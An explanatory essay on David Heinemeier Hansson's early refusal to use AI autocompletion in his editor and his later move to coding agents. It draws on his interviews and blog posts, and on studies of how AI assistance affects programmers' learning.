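# David Heinemeier Hansson's early skepticism of AI coding assistants and autocompletion

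## Hansson and the first AI coding tools

David Heinemeier Hansson, known to most programmers as DHH, is a Danish programmer and the creator of Ruby on Rails, a widely used framework for building websites. By 2023 he was using AI chatbots in his work, and by 2025 he used them all day. But until late 2025 he refused to let AI write code in his editor. He said that the suggestions interrupted his thinking, that he did not learn what he did not type, that he enjoyed writing code, and that the code AI produced was not good enough. He changed his practice soon after coding agents, a different kind of tool, became much better.

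Hansson created Rails, which he dates to 2003 on his personal website. It is a framework, a body of ready-made code on which programmers build their own applications, and is written in Ruby, a programming language whose designer put the happiness of the programmer first. Hansson is also co-owner and chief technology officer of 37signals, the company behind the project-management service Basecamp and the email service HEY. He has written four books about work and business with his partner there, Jason Fried. Programmers listen to him largely because so many of them have used what he made. Shopify, Airbnb and GitHub all started on Rails, and Hansson says the companies that did so are together worth more than half a trillion dollars. The programmer Thorsten Ball called Rails the reason he has a career in *Joy and curiosity 67*, the last issue of his newsletter for 2025.

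### One autocompletion, step by step

Text editors completed text for programmers long before AI. Hansson used TextMate, a plain text editor for the Mac, for twenty years, and he praised its small conveniences in *Finding the last editor*, a blog post from early 2024. One key completed a word from the other words in the document. When he typed "doo" and pressed Tab, a shortcut he had set up himself inserted the skeleton of a Ruby block. These aids act only when the programmer presses a key, and the programmer knows more or less what will appear.

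AI autocompletion removed both conditions. GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, launched Copilot with OpenAI on 29 June 2021. In the announcement, which Michael Tsai (2021) quoted in *GitHub Copilot*, the company promised suggestions for whole lines or functions, fast enough to use while typing, and named Ruby among the languages the preview handled especially well. The suggestions came from Codex, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text and code to predict more of it. Jeremy Howard (2021) explained the principle in *Is GitHub Copilot a blessing, or a curse?* with an example from English. To predict whether "day" or "dog" should follow the word "hot", a system has to use the rest of the sentence. Codex predicted code in the same way, and OpenAI had trained it on the public code on GitHub.

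Suppose that a programmer is writing a to-do application in Ruby and has opened the file that describes a single to-do. The programmer types the first line of a new method, which is a named piece of code that other code can call. This one should answer whether the to-do is late:

```ruby
def overdue?
  due_on < Date.today
end
```

The programmer writes only the first line. When the programmer pauses, the editor sends the model the cursor position and the surrounding code, which mentions a date called `due_on` somewhere further up. The model returns the continuation it rates as likely. The editor then shows the second and third lines in grey after the cursor, but they are not yet part of the file. If the programmer presses Tab, the grey text becomes ordinary code. If the programmer types something else, the grey text disappears, and the editor may offer another suggestion a few words later.

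The two grey lines look right but contain two mistakes. The method stops with an error if a to-do has no due date, and it still counts a to-do that somebody finished last week as overdue. A programmer who knows the application will probably notice the mistakes, but only by reading the suggestion as carefully as a colleague's work. The programmer has to read every suggestion this way, even those they reject.

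Howard, a machine-learning researcher who tried Copilot within three weeks of its launch, accepted some of its suggestions, edited others and rejected others. He accepted a Python function for writing text to a file, but later pointed out that the language already included a better one. He had to edit a test that failed because Copilot had left a folder out of the list of expected files. When Copilot suggested a meaningless function full of nearly identical lines, he called up a list of alternatives instead. Howard cited OpenAI's own paper on Codex, which reported that 29 percent of the model's answers were correct. Codex wrote what programmers on GitHub would probably have written, and Copilot did not try to run the result.

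Cursor and Windsurf, which Hansson later named alongside Copilot, are complete code editors with AI built in. By mid-2025 both offered chat and agent modes as well as autocompletion, so it is not always clear which function someone complaining about "Cursor" that year meant.

### The chat assistant and the agent

Copilot came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and Simon Willison (2024) has called it the first widely used tool built on an LLM. ChatGPT made the second kind of tool, the chat assistant, familiar. A chat assistant answers questions in its own window, and its code enters the program only if the programmer copies it or types it in. A programmer writing the to-do application might ask how to compare a date with today's when the date may be missing, read the explanation, and go back to the editor to write the line. GitHub added a chat function to Copilot in 2023.

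During the years when Hansson refused to use AI in his editor, he still used it elsewhere. In a July 2025 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for DHH*), he said that he used AI "in a separate window" and did not let it drive his code. He added that if somebody took it away, he would hardly know how to look things up on the internet any more. Two months earlier, in *Coding should be a vibe!*, Hansson (2025) had listed what he used it for: looking up APIs (the commands through which one program uses another), clarifying concepts, and answering stupid questions.

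A coding agent is an LLM that works through a task by itself, editing files, running commands and tests, and checking its own work. The software that makes this possible is called an agent harness. It connects the model to the file system, the web and the terminal (the window where programmers type commands). In *Promoting AI agents*, Hansson (2026) attributed the previous year's progress partly to better models but more to the tools added around them.

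In the to-do example, a programmer could ask an agent to mark late to-dos in red and leave out the finished ones. The agent would search the project for the relevant files, write the method, and change the page that displays the list. It might then write a test that includes a to-do without a date, run it, get the error described above, correct the method, and run the test again. The result can still be wrong, because the agent may misread the request or test the wrong thing. But it can find some of its mistakes before the programmer sees them, which Copilot could not do in 2021. Hansson said in *AI Revisited*, a January 2026 podcast episode from 37signals, that such tasks took anywhere from ten seconds to several minutes.

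Hansson's favourite way to distinguish these tools was by who had the keyboard. The comparison comes from pair programming, which became fashionable in the 2000s. Two programmers share one machine, and one types, or "drives", while the other watches, suggests improvements and looks things up. GitHub advertised Copilot as "Your AI pair programmer". Hansson used the same phrase in 2025, but for the chat assistant, which advised him while he typed. In January 2026, he compared autocompletion to a partner who keeps stealing the keyboard.

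The comparison describes the mechanics accurately. With a chat assistant, only the programmer writes in the file. Autocompletion writes where the programmer is typing, so control can pass back and forth several times within a line, and the software starts each exchange. An agent works separately, as if at its own keyboard. The programmer hands over a task, watches or does something else, and gets back a finished change to review. In *AI Revisited*, Hansson described the agent as working "alongside you, not sort of on top of you".

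### What Hansson said, and when

These are the main statements from which one can reconstruct his position:

- Early 2024: *Finding the last editor*, blog post
- December 2024: *The premise trap*, blog post
- 13 May 2025: *Coding should be a vibe!*, blog post
- 12 July 2025: first interview with Lex Fridman
- January 2026: *Promoting AI agents*, blog post of 7 January, and *AI Revisited*, podcast episode
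- April 2026: interview with the Pragmatic Engineer podcast, which The Pixel Pioneers reposted as *DHH’s new way of writing code* (2026)
- June 2026: interview with Robby Russell (2026), in *On Rails*, a podcast
- August 2026: second interview with Fridman, in the later Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*

Some of the dates are more certain than others. The first post dates from early 2024, because in it Hansson was still looking for a replacement for TextMate, and he wrote that September in *Wonderful vi* (Hansson, 2024) that he had been using the editor Neovim since February. The December date for *The premise trap* comes from a news site article, Villpress' *Ruby on Rails Creator Says AI Coding Tools Are ‘Superb Junior Programmers,’*, and fits the post's place between the other two. Podpage's *#474* (2025) gives the day of the first Fridman interview, and Fridman opened the second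 by saying that thirteen months had passed.

The larger difficulty is that no blog post by Hansson about Copilot has surfaced from the two and a half years after its release in June 2021. He also writes on X, where he may well have mentioned it in passing. The closest source is *When to Jump into AI*, a 37signals podcast episode from June 2023, in which he talked about ChatGPT but did not mention Copilot or suggestions in the editor. He had used ChatGPT "a fair bit" for programming and thought the hype was out of control. He likened it to older code generators, which save time on repetitive code with obscure syntax but leave people stuck when they need to change something they do not understand.

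Hansson's silence may simply mean that he didn't come across AI suggestions in his daily work in 2021 and 2022. Copilot started as an extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's editor, which he had tried but not adopted. He was still writing his code in TextMate. This is a guess, but it would also explain why his early comments on AI are about chat.

His dislike of Copilot is therefore documented mostly in later recollection. When he told Fridman in July 2025 which tools he had tried, he named Cursor and Windsurf. His plainest statement about Copilot is in *Promoting AI agents*, where he wrote that the autocompletion of Copilot and Cursor "left me cold". By then he preferred agents and was explaining why. The earlier statements broadly agree with this recollection, but the record doesn't show when the dislike began or how long he had tried Copilot before forming it.

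Other people's summaries have also made Hansson's refusal sound more absolute than it was. According to the episode description in Metacast's *DHH's new way of writing code*, he told Fridman that he typed out all his code. But in the Fridman interview he mentioned some vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI and reading little or none of the code. He had done it when he only wanted to see an idea take shape.

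Hansson's later account of his views does not quite fit what he said in July 2025. The announcement of Russell's podcast describes a reversal, but in August 2026 Hansson told Fridman that his opinions were the same as a year before. He said he had disliked the "mode of AI we were offered", meaning autocompletion and, as a way of producing code, the chatbot. By July 2025, however, he had already used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for the terminal, and called it his preferred way of using Claude. He found it too slow and went on typing his code himself.

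## Why Hansson kept AI out of the editor

Hansson typed his code himself for two practical reasons. Suggestions interrupted his thinking, and he did not learn from code that AI had written for him. Both problems led him to keep AI in a separate window, but they are distinct. A tool that made suggestions only on request would not interrupt him, and he might still learn nothing from using it.

### Finishing a thought

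Hansson wrote in *Promoting AI agents* that he disliked autocompletion because he wanted to finish his own thoughts and sentences when he coded. He added that he had expressed this on the Lex Fridman Podcast the summer before. In that interview's main discussion of AI, however, he said he did not enjoy writing with Cursor and Windsurf because he felt his competence slipping and because typing code was the part he liked. The closest he came to complaining of interruption was saying that he lost his "immediacy with the material".

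Later in the same interview, while arguing against engineering managers, Hansson said that companies should leave programmers alone for "long stretches of uninterrupted time", since both happiness and productivity depend on it. He was talking about meetings, which interrupt programmers for much longer than a suggestion in the middle of a line, but suggestions can come hundreds of times a day.

Hansson gave a fuller account on the Pragmatic Engineer podcast in April 2026. He said using Copilot or Cursor was like talking to somebody who won't let you finish a sentence and keeps guessing what you mean. He found the guesses wrong so often that even the time they saved felt like a nuisance. He didn't think the tools had helped him overall, but he conceded that "maybe I gave up too soon".

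In the to-do application, a programmer who has just typed `def overdue?` may still be deciding whether a finished to-do can be overdue at all. If the editor suggests `due_on < Date.today` at that moment, the programmer is judging code before deciding what it should do. Even a correct suggestion interrupts that decision, and an incorrect one adds the work of finding the mistake.

Hansson also worried that programmers would stop judging the code AI suggested. His interviewer recalled that Cursor had given away a Tab key as a promotion. Hansson responded by describing an episode of *The Simpsons* in which Homer has a mechanical bird press Enter for him, and the bird keeps pressing it when a warning about the nuclear core appears. For a while he thought the whole industry was heading that way, and he joked that he had considered growing potatoes instead.

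What Hansson told Fridman about pair programming with people helps explain his remark about the partner who steals the keyboard. He found pairing interesting but, as an introvert, could stand only about five minutes of it. A chat assistant gave him the parts he found useful, advice and a second opinion, whenever he asked, but autocompletion reproduced what he disliked about pairing.

Other programmers had reached the same point earlier. *Changing my relationship with GitHub Copilot* (2023) is a blog post by a programmer who had used Copilot on personal projects for about five months. Copilot helped a great deal at first. The programmer, who had two children and a job, could still get something done in the evenings when tired, including a parser for a home-made programming language. But the programmer gradually stopped writing code for fun, without suspecting that the editor was the cause.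 After turning off Copilot, automatic error messages and syntax highlighting, the programmer enjoyed coding again within days. The programmer later brought Copilot back, but set it to make suggestions only at the press of a key.

That arrangement makes Copilot work like the word completion in TextMate, which acted only when Hansson pressed a key. This suggests that the problem is unrequested suggestions rather than completion itself. People also seem to differ in how much such interruptions bother them. The same blogger had needed to turn off the spellchecker at school because each red line destroyed a train of thought, while most classmates left theirs on with no difficulty.

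GitHub Copilot waits 200 milliseconds before showing a suggestion it has already stored, because one that appears too quickly can interrupt typing, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). The paper also describes a randomized test in Visual Studio Code in which Copilot held back some suggestions for one group of users. That group dismissed 22.4 percent fewer suggestions than the others and accepted only 1.5 percent fewer, a difference well within chance. Copilot had evidently been showing many suggestions that users didn't want.

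This supports Hansson's complaint about nuisance, although a count of dismissed suggestions doesn't show whether they interrupted a developer's thinking. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study of developers in their ordinary work, is more relevant to his point about thinking. Timing strongly affected how developers responded to unrequested help, and the study recommends offering it at natural breaks in a task, such as after a failed test, whereas autocompletion mostly makes suggestions between those breaks.

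### Omakub and the Bash conditional

Hansson's argument about learning comes from his work on Omakub, a collection of scripts that set up an Ubuntu computer the way he likes it. He made it when he moved to Linux, around the beginning of 2024. He wrote it in Bash, the command language of the Linux terminal, in which he had never written any serious amount of code. He knew what he wanted and could have expressed it in Ruby, so he asked AI for the Bash. He then noticed that he kept asking for the same conditional.

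Hansson did not say which conditional it was. A script that sets up a computer often has to check whether a file already exists, so it may have been something like this. In Ruby:

```ruby
if File.exist?(path)
  puts "Already installed"
end
```

And in Bash:

```bash
if [ -e "$path" ]; then
  echo "Already installed"
fi
```

The logic is identical, and a Ruby programmer can more or less read the Bash version without having learned Bash. Writing it from memory is harder. `-e` tests whether something exists, `-d` whether it is a directory, and `-z` whether text is empty. Bash requires the spaces inside the square brackets. Without the space after the first bracket, it looks for a command called `[-e` and fails. The block ends with `fi`, which is `if` backwards. Hansson had understood conditionals for decades, but he was failing to learn Bash's notation because he could always ask for it again.

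Hansson told Fridman that when AI wrote the code he could "literally feel competence draining out of my fingers", and that he had felt this most while working on Omakub. It scared him a little. He decided to keep consulting AI but to type all the code himself. He said he then learned Bash successfully for the first time and enjoyed being a beginner again. He also felt confident that with AI's help he could get an iPhone app into the App Store within a week, though he had not done that kind of programming for about six years.

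Keeping AI in a separate window stops it from interrupting the programmer, and typing the code by hand helps the programmer learn it. A programmer who pastes code from a chat assistant can learn as little as one who uses autocompletion. While working on Omakub, Hansson failed to learn the conditionals he was asking AI for. The episode is therefore evidence against taking finished code from AI by any route, and offers little evidence about autocompletion in particular.

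Hansson told Fridman that "you learn with your fingers" and compared programming to the guitar, which nobody learns to play by watching videos. The comparison is only partly apt, because playing the guitar is a skill of the hands. Hansson could already type, but he couldn't recall `-e` and `fi` without looking them up. Typing the line from memory exercises that recall, which may not happen if the answer is visible in the next window.

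He also estimated that a day of having AI explain things left him perhaps half a percent smarter, and a day of letting it lead the work on Omakub perhaps half a percent dumber. He pointed out that the gain compounds. He plainly meant the figures only to show which direction he felt he was going in. Taken literally, 250 working days of the gain would make him about three and a half times as smart, and 250 days of the loss would leave him with less than a third of what he started with.

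### Fridman's replies, and the Rails generators

Fridman said part of his brain agreed completely and part did not. He thought AI belonged in learning, and that a tool like Cursor could have a learning mode that made the programmer type certain things, though he conceded that no current system did this. He also thought that vibe coding, if it included patiently correcting the result, might be a skill in its own right, and that someone who trained it seriously could end up ahead of people who wrote everything from scratch. He admitted that he was worse at editing code he had not written, and Hansson replied that everyone is.

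Hansson called the idea of the expert prompter a pipe dream. He had worked with several professional editors on his books, and all of them could write. He thought people learn to correct work by first learning to do it. And if AI became good enough to need no correction, anyone could ask it for a program without special skill.

This leaves out the case in between, where AI does most of the work well but a person still has to decide what to ask for and whether to trust the answer. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they could not do before. About one in eight described new kinds of work, centred on building for AI agents and directing them, which is at least consistent with Fridman's idea that directing AI might be a skill. But Choudhuri also concluded that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably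 judge its own work, and that developers have to supply the missing judgment. Hansson's point was that this judgment comes from having written programs.

Rails itself includes generators, commands that write code for the programmer. With a single command, a beginner can create a working blog, complete with database tables and pages, without knowing how to add comments to it. If Hansson was happy to give beginners code they had not typed and did not understand, it is fair to ask why AI should be worse.

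He made the comparison himself in the 2025 interview. He said he wants beginners to see something in their browser before they understand anything, because it is "an invitation to learn more". A newcomer can start with the part of Rails that handles the database and learn SQL, the language of databases, a week later. But he gets angry when people conclude that programmers no longer need to be competent because the generator, or now the AI, will figure everything out.

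By that standard, AI-written code can also be an invitation, and it eventually was for Hansson, who did learn Bash. But a generator produces only a standard starting point, so a beginner who wants to add comments to the blog has to learn how the blog works. AI will add the comments and whatever features come next, so the programmer may never have to learn.

PPC Land, a trade news site, collected reactions to the interview. One person rejected Hansson's premise, arguing that learning to code is never the point because what matters is building software. That is a reasonable answer for someone who only wants the software. Another developer had settled on a compromise close to Hansson's own, letting the LLM suggest code and then retyping it to learn something.

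### Testing the claim about learning

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe a randomized trial, run as part of a project at Anthropic, that resembles the Omakub episode quite closely. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. Half could also ask a chat assistant that saw their code and would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

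The programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suspect this is because the median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the task and had to fix them, while the median programmer with AI ran into one.

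The scores varied a great deal with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | Programmers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
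| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

In 2025, Hansson worked most like the seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They did about as well as the programmers without AI and were slightly faster. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The top row is also a problem for Hansson's rule, because those two programmers let AI write the code and still understood it by questioning the assistant afterwards. Anthropic mentions that ChatGPT and Claude Code now have modes meant to encourage this sort of understanding, which partly provide the tool Fridman had asked for.

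The trial also comes close to directly testing the idea of learning with the fingers. Nine programmers pasted the assistant's code into their files, and nine others retyped it. The retypers took longer and did no better on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin conclude that mental effort may matter more than time spent on the task. The result counts against retyping as a way to learn, and against the most literal version of Hansson's claim.

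That does not settle whether retyping helps people learn Bash, though. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required people to write code because they did not want syntax errors to affect the scores. They also expect remembering syntax to matter less as AI tools spread. But syntax was what Hansson had failed to learn, and retyping may well help people remember it even if it does nothing for their understanding.

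The programmers with AI scored lower on average at every level of experience. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. Hansson was likewise an experienced programmer learning something new when he worked in Bash. Shen and Tamkin tested only chat, but they expect the loss to be larger with autocompletion and agents, since neither requires the programmer to think through a question.

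The wider evidence comes mainly from students. In AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed 52 studies that could show cause and effect, many of them set in universities despite the title. They distinguish between using AI to understand new material and using it to produce the work. Using it to understand appears more likely to help learning, although neither use helps consistently. In one of the studies, Canadian undergraduates who were new to programming had AI generate complete solutions. They did well on the task but showed little understanding of the code or the ideas behind it. Hansson made roughly the same distinction between asking AI for explanations and letting it write the code.

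Hansson's feeling of getting smarter every day may be unreliable. According to the same review, students often report better experiences of learning with AI even when they have not learned more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a related problem with logic puzzles, where people's results with AI overstated how well they did afterwards without it. His feeling of getting dumber on Omakub has better support, since the programmers who had AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial also reported learning less and did in fact learn less.

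### An expert's Ruby

All of this concerns people learning something new. By 2025 Hansson had been writing Ruby for more than twenty years, and he told Fridman that he did not use AI very much for Ruby code. With Ruby, the danger was forgetting what he knew. A trial of about an hour cannot show whether or how quickly a skill fades after two decades of practice. Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether even students' gains last long term.

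Hansson relied instead on what he had seen happen to other people. Great programmers in large companies get promoted, spend their days in meetings and stop writing code. He said they don't forget everything, but they invariably lose touch. However, promoted programmers usually also stop reading code closely, hunting for errors and deciding how the parts of a program should fit together, all of which someone supervising AI may still do every day. The comparison therefore can't show which of these activities keeps a programmer competent. Hansson also didn't want to give up typing code because, as he told Fridman, he enjoyed programming too much.

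## Writing code by hand as craft and joy

Hansson preferred to type his own code long before AI tools could write it for him. In his early-2024 post about replacing TextMate, he said he wanted a plain text editor so that he would have to design programs and frameworks that needed nothing more. He wrote that typing everything by hand makes a programmer very sensitive to whatever doesn't need to be there. He compared this to climbing without ropes, but without the risk of death, and chose the harder way because "the constraint has value".

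### What typing exposes

Suppose that a web application stores a finished report for five days so that it doesn't have to calculate it again. Programs usually count such periods in seconds, so the programmer might write:

```ruby
Rails.cache.write("report", report, expires_in: 432000) # five days
```

Hansson got tired of this sort of thing and added a method to Ruby's numbers, so that a Rails programmer can write:

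```ruby
Rails.cache.write("report", report, expires_in: 5.days)
```

Hansson told the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025 that people tolerate more boilerplate in languages with very good tools, because nobody really types it. Boilerplate is the repetitive code needed before a program will work. A programmer who has to work out every few weeks that five days is 432,000 seconds, and explain the number in a comment, has a reason to look for something better. If the editor fills in both the number and the comment, the programmer no longer has that reason, so the clumsy line stays. Hansson wanted to type every element himself so that he would stay "in the world where Ruby is beautiful".

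This argument is more about design than pleasure, and it suits Hansson unusually well because he could remove anything superfluous he noticed in Rails for everybody. A programmer at an insurance company who uses somebody else's framework often has to keep typing the superfluous code.

He also told Fridman "I don't auto-complete", which was not literally true. He used word completion and abbreviations in TextMate, and he had recorded a macro that turned a single word into an empty method with that name. After moving to Neovim, Hansson praised it for needing so few keystrokes. Typing `ciq`, for "change inside quotes", deletes the text between two quotation marks and leaves the cursor there, ready for new text. He compared combining such commands to performing special moves in the video game *Street Fighter*. He evidently never objected to all automation, and he enjoyed carrying out an edit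 he had already chosen, quickly and with some skill.

### The dispute over types

The same taste had led him into an argument about programming languages in May 2023. In a statically typed language, each variable holds one kind of value, such as a number, a piece of text or a user, and the programmer often has to write down which kind. The editor can then complete names and point out mistakes before the program runs. In Ruby, which is dynamically typed, a variable can hold any kind of value, and a mismatch normally shows up only when the program runs.

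Hansson complained on Twitter that TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with static types, had "sucked out much of the joy" of writing JavaScript, according to Slashdot's *Why the Creator of Ruby on Rails Prefers Dynamic Typing*. In his blog post *Programming types and mindsets*, he did not try to prove that dynamic typing was better. He thought most arguments about typing were rationalizations of taste, and he regretted having once put other people's preference for static types down to a lack of education or competence. He wrote that people's minds differ and that both camps had produced excellent and awful software.

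Wagner (2023), in *Programming types and (incorrect) mindsets*, replied that there were effectively no good arguments for dynamic typing. He teaches beginners Python, another dynamically typed language, but thinks it is easy to learn despite its lack of types. He argued that the complaint about extra typing was out of date, because compilers can now work out most types for themselves. Programmers mainly still have to write the line that declares what a function accepts and returns, which he wanted to keep because it helps the next person understand the code. He preferred to use his tools to see what was going on "from within my editor".

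Hansson brought editors into it in the early-2024 post, where he wrote that explicitly typed languages basically require an IDE, or integrated development environment, to flow. An IDE is a code editor with many built-in aids. His example in the 2025 interview was a line like this one in Java, which names the user three times:

```java
User user = new User();
```

The Ruby version is `user = User.new`. But Java has also allowed `var user = new User();` for years, so Wagner is largely right about the repetition. Hansson acknowledged to Fridman that such shortcuts exist. Several Slashdot readers objected, more practically, that types keep large teams organized and let the IDE help. By 2025, Hansson accepted that a program with ten million lines and thousands of programmers needs different methods, but he objected to imposing them on one person building a product in a bedroom.

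Wagner wanted an editor that helped with the work, while Hansson wanted a language so plain that he would need little help from one. AI autocompletion provides far more help than an IDE and makes boilerplate even easier to write.

### "Coding should be a vibe!"

In *Coding should be a vibe!*, Hansson made the same case against handing whole projects to AI. He suggested that vibe coding appeals to programmers partly because so many work in languages and frameworks that are unpleasant to use. He said he would want to get out of writing code too if he found it a chore. But he argued that AI only hides the unpleasant code, and compared this to tidying a room by stuffing the mess under the bed.

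His alternative was a language that makes less mess. Hansson made programmer happiness, Yukihiro Matsumoto's aim for Ruby, the first principle of Rails. As a small example, he told Fridman that Ruby's interactive console accepts both `exit` and `quit` because people are likely to try either. For years, typing `exit` in Python's console produced instructions on how to exit. Ruby used to be slow partly because of such priorities, although Hansson says it is now fast as well.

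For Hansson, a Ruby programmer therefore has no reason to escape writing code or give it up to AI. He had turned down the move into management for most of his career because he liked writing Ruby more than anything else at work. He saw no point in becoming "a project manager for a murder of AI crows", and said he would retire before permanently handing AI the keyboard.

Hansson offered no evidence for the diagnosis, though he qualified it with "partly". People who like their language may still want to finish the program sooner, and they may also enjoy the help. Two months later, Fridman told him that programming with AI was more fun because it was like having a smart and very encouraging friend whom he could correct. Hansson admitted he hadn't thought of it that way.

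Ugly code matters only if somebody has to look at it. In August 2026, Hansson said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Rust was the ugliest programming language of probably the last forty years, and that reading it was like pouring acid in his eyes. He had still used agents to build applications in Rust, because the resulting programs are efficient and avoid many memory errors. He had earlier accused AI of hiding ugliness in code, but he was now glad to have it deal with Rust's.

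In his 2025 post, Hansson treated the pleasure of beautiful code and the pleasure of writing it as one thing. But in the *DHH* episode of On Rails, from June 2026, he called Ruby a constant delight "whether I'm writing it or watching an agent do it", so a programmer can evidently enjoy beautiful code without writing it.

### Playing the song yourself

In the July 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hansson said that the finished program may be the economic value of programming but is "not the only human value". Anyone can listen to a perfect recording of "Stairway to Heaven" on Spotify, he argued, yet people still learn to play it because the joy is in commanding the guitar. He found the joy of programming in typing the code himself. If he had cared only about results, he said, he could have become a project manager twenty years earlier.

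This is a better argument than the one about unpleasant languages because it holds however good AI becomes. Even a flawless program can't replace the experience of writing it, just as a flawless recording can't replace playing the music. But unlike an amateur guitarist, a programmer has customers waiting, and every hour spent typing code that AI could have produced is an hour not spent on something else they want.

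Hansson didn't always insist on the pleasure of writing code by hand, and he saw nothing wrong with his own occasional vibe coding. He had come to programming for the results too, wanting games as a child and websites later. He thought of PHP, which he used before Ruby, as something to hit the computer with until it gave him the application he wanted. He came to think of himself as a programmer only because of Ruby.

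He also accepted that writing code by hand might lose its economic value and become like keeping horses, which people still do for pleasure but no longer for transport. He was quite skeptical of a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would write 90 percent of all code by the end of 2025, but he thought demand for programmers had perhaps peaked. If it ended tomorrow, he said, he should feel gratitude rather than regret, because he had spent nearly thirty years doing what he liked best and had made millions of dollars from it.

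He therefore advised young programmers to learn programming if they liked it. Since nobody can say whether it will last as a career, they should choose something they won't regret if they have to retrain. He thought about new products at 37signals in much the same way. If nobody wanted one, he would at least have had another chance to write beautiful Ruby.

It is easier to be grateful after thirty well-paid years of programming than after three, when a programmer may love the work just as much but still need it to pay the rent. Hansson returned to the subject in August 2026 and conceded that his acceptance of whatever happened could look like privilege, but said he had felt the same way before he had money.

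### Reasons for other people

Hansson's pleasure in typing code gives an employer little reason to pay for it, but as co-owner of 37signals, he didn't need anyone's permission. He did have an economic argument for Ruby, based on a calculation from about ten years before the 2025 interview. The company was then spending around 15 percent of its operating budget on servers for its Ruby applications. A language twice as fast would have saved about 7 percent of that budget, but he reckoned that making programmers even 10 percent more productive would be worth far more.

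That doesn't quite work on wages alone. Even if the other 85 percent of the budget had all gone to programmers, producing the same work with a team 10 percent more productive would have saved only about eight percentage points. Hansson must have been counting the value of the extra software as well. He then told Fridman that people were excited about AI because it let each programmer do more, which was also why he had been excited about Ruby in the early 2000s. That argument is awkward for anyone defending handwritten code, because an employer who chose Ruby for productivity should choose AI too, once it is more productive.

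Careful code also costs less to change. Hansson said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2026 that this had been his economic case for taking care over every line for 25 years, and that the case depended on people making the changes. With agents making them, he thought the savings were shrinking fast. Some remained, because AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and agents need fewer tokens to work on a well-organized program. But this is a reason to want good code regardless of who writes it.

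The joy argument offers nothing to a programmer who wants only the result, and Hansson didn't claim otherwise. The commenter in PPC Land's coverage who put building software first also thought that everyone must now learn with AI. This hardly answers Hansson, who had already granted that the economic value might lie in the program. But most people who pay for software do put the result first, as did Hansson himself on the days when he vibe coded. He even welcomed vibe coding for people who cannot program, though he wouldn't call them programmers. He compared it to Excel, which let accountants build business models that had previously required a programmer.

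In *Joy and Curiosity 76*, Ball gives a reason for writing code by hand that an employer might accept. He had typed perhaps ten or twenty lines that week, while Amp, a coding agent, had produced far more for him. When asked at a meetup why he still wrote any by hand, he answered that building software means learning what a program should do and why your first ideas were naive. Hansson agreed in August 2026 that nobody knows what they want in advance, but he thought people discover it by using an early version, which an agent can write in minutes. Both can be right, because using a program reveals some problems but not those visible only in its code.

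By then agents were writing all the new code for his latest Linux project, and Fridman asked whether he felt sad that writing beautiful code by hand was becoming less useful. Hansson said no, because he had done it for 25 years and that was enough. A year earlier he would have expected to be more attached to it. He thought he wasn't because he had "found something more fun", which was having an idea and seeing it exist almost at once. He had wanted that from computers before he fell in love with Ruby. He also doubted that the old way had been joyful much of the time, guessing that an average programmer might have spent 25, 100 or 200 of 2,000 working hours a year in a state of flow. He said he would probably be a little bitter if AI had taken away work he loved and given him work he hated.

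## Code quality and the turn to agents

Hansson also objected that AI wrote bad code. Unlike his pleasure in typing, this objection depended on how good the models were, and he hoped they would improve. In *The premise trap*, from December 2024, he compared AI to "a superb junior programmer" with an encyclopedic knowledge of syntax and APIs, whose solutions tended to be too complicated and subtly wrong.

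### The premise trap

Hansson knew from reviewing junior programmers' work that it is easy to start improving a first draft and spend far too long on the details before questioning its assumptions about how to solve the problem.

As an invented example, suppose that the to-do application groups its to-dos into projects, and a programmer asks AI to show the number of overdue to-dos beside each project. The AI adds a column called `overdue_count` to the table of projects and updates it whenever somebody saves a to-do:

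```ruby
class Todo < ApplicationRecord
  belongs_to :project
  after_save :update_overdue_count

  def update_overdue_count
    late = project.todos.select(&:overdue?)
    project.update(overdue_count: late.size)
  end
end
```

The reviewer finds that the count stays the same when somebody deletes a to-do, and that moving a to-do to another project leaves the old project's count wrong. The code also loads every to-do in the project just to count a few of them. An hour later, the reviewer has fixed all this and written tests, but the count is still wrong every morning because to-dos become overdue at midnight, when nobody is saving anything.

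The draft assumed that the count changes only when somebody changes a to-do. Without that assumption there is no reason to store the count at all, and the program can work it out whenever it displays the page:

```ruby
class Project < ApplicationRecord
  has_many :todos

  def overdue_count
    todos.where(finished: false).where("due_on < ?", Date.today).count
  end
end
```

To catch the mistake at the start, the reviewer would have had to ask when a to-do becomes overdue, and anyone who asks that has done most of the work of writing the second version. This is why Hansson thought that asking AI for a whole system, or even a subsystem, would rarely save time for senior programmers who care about the quality of the result. He thought understanding the choices behind the code takes as long as doing the work.

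Hansson had been using AI models for a year, and none had produced great code in areas he knew well. They occasionally showed promise, but nearly everything they wrote needed substantial rework. In both Ruby and JavaScript, he kept finding needless dependencies on outside packages, long-winded code and architectural dead ends.

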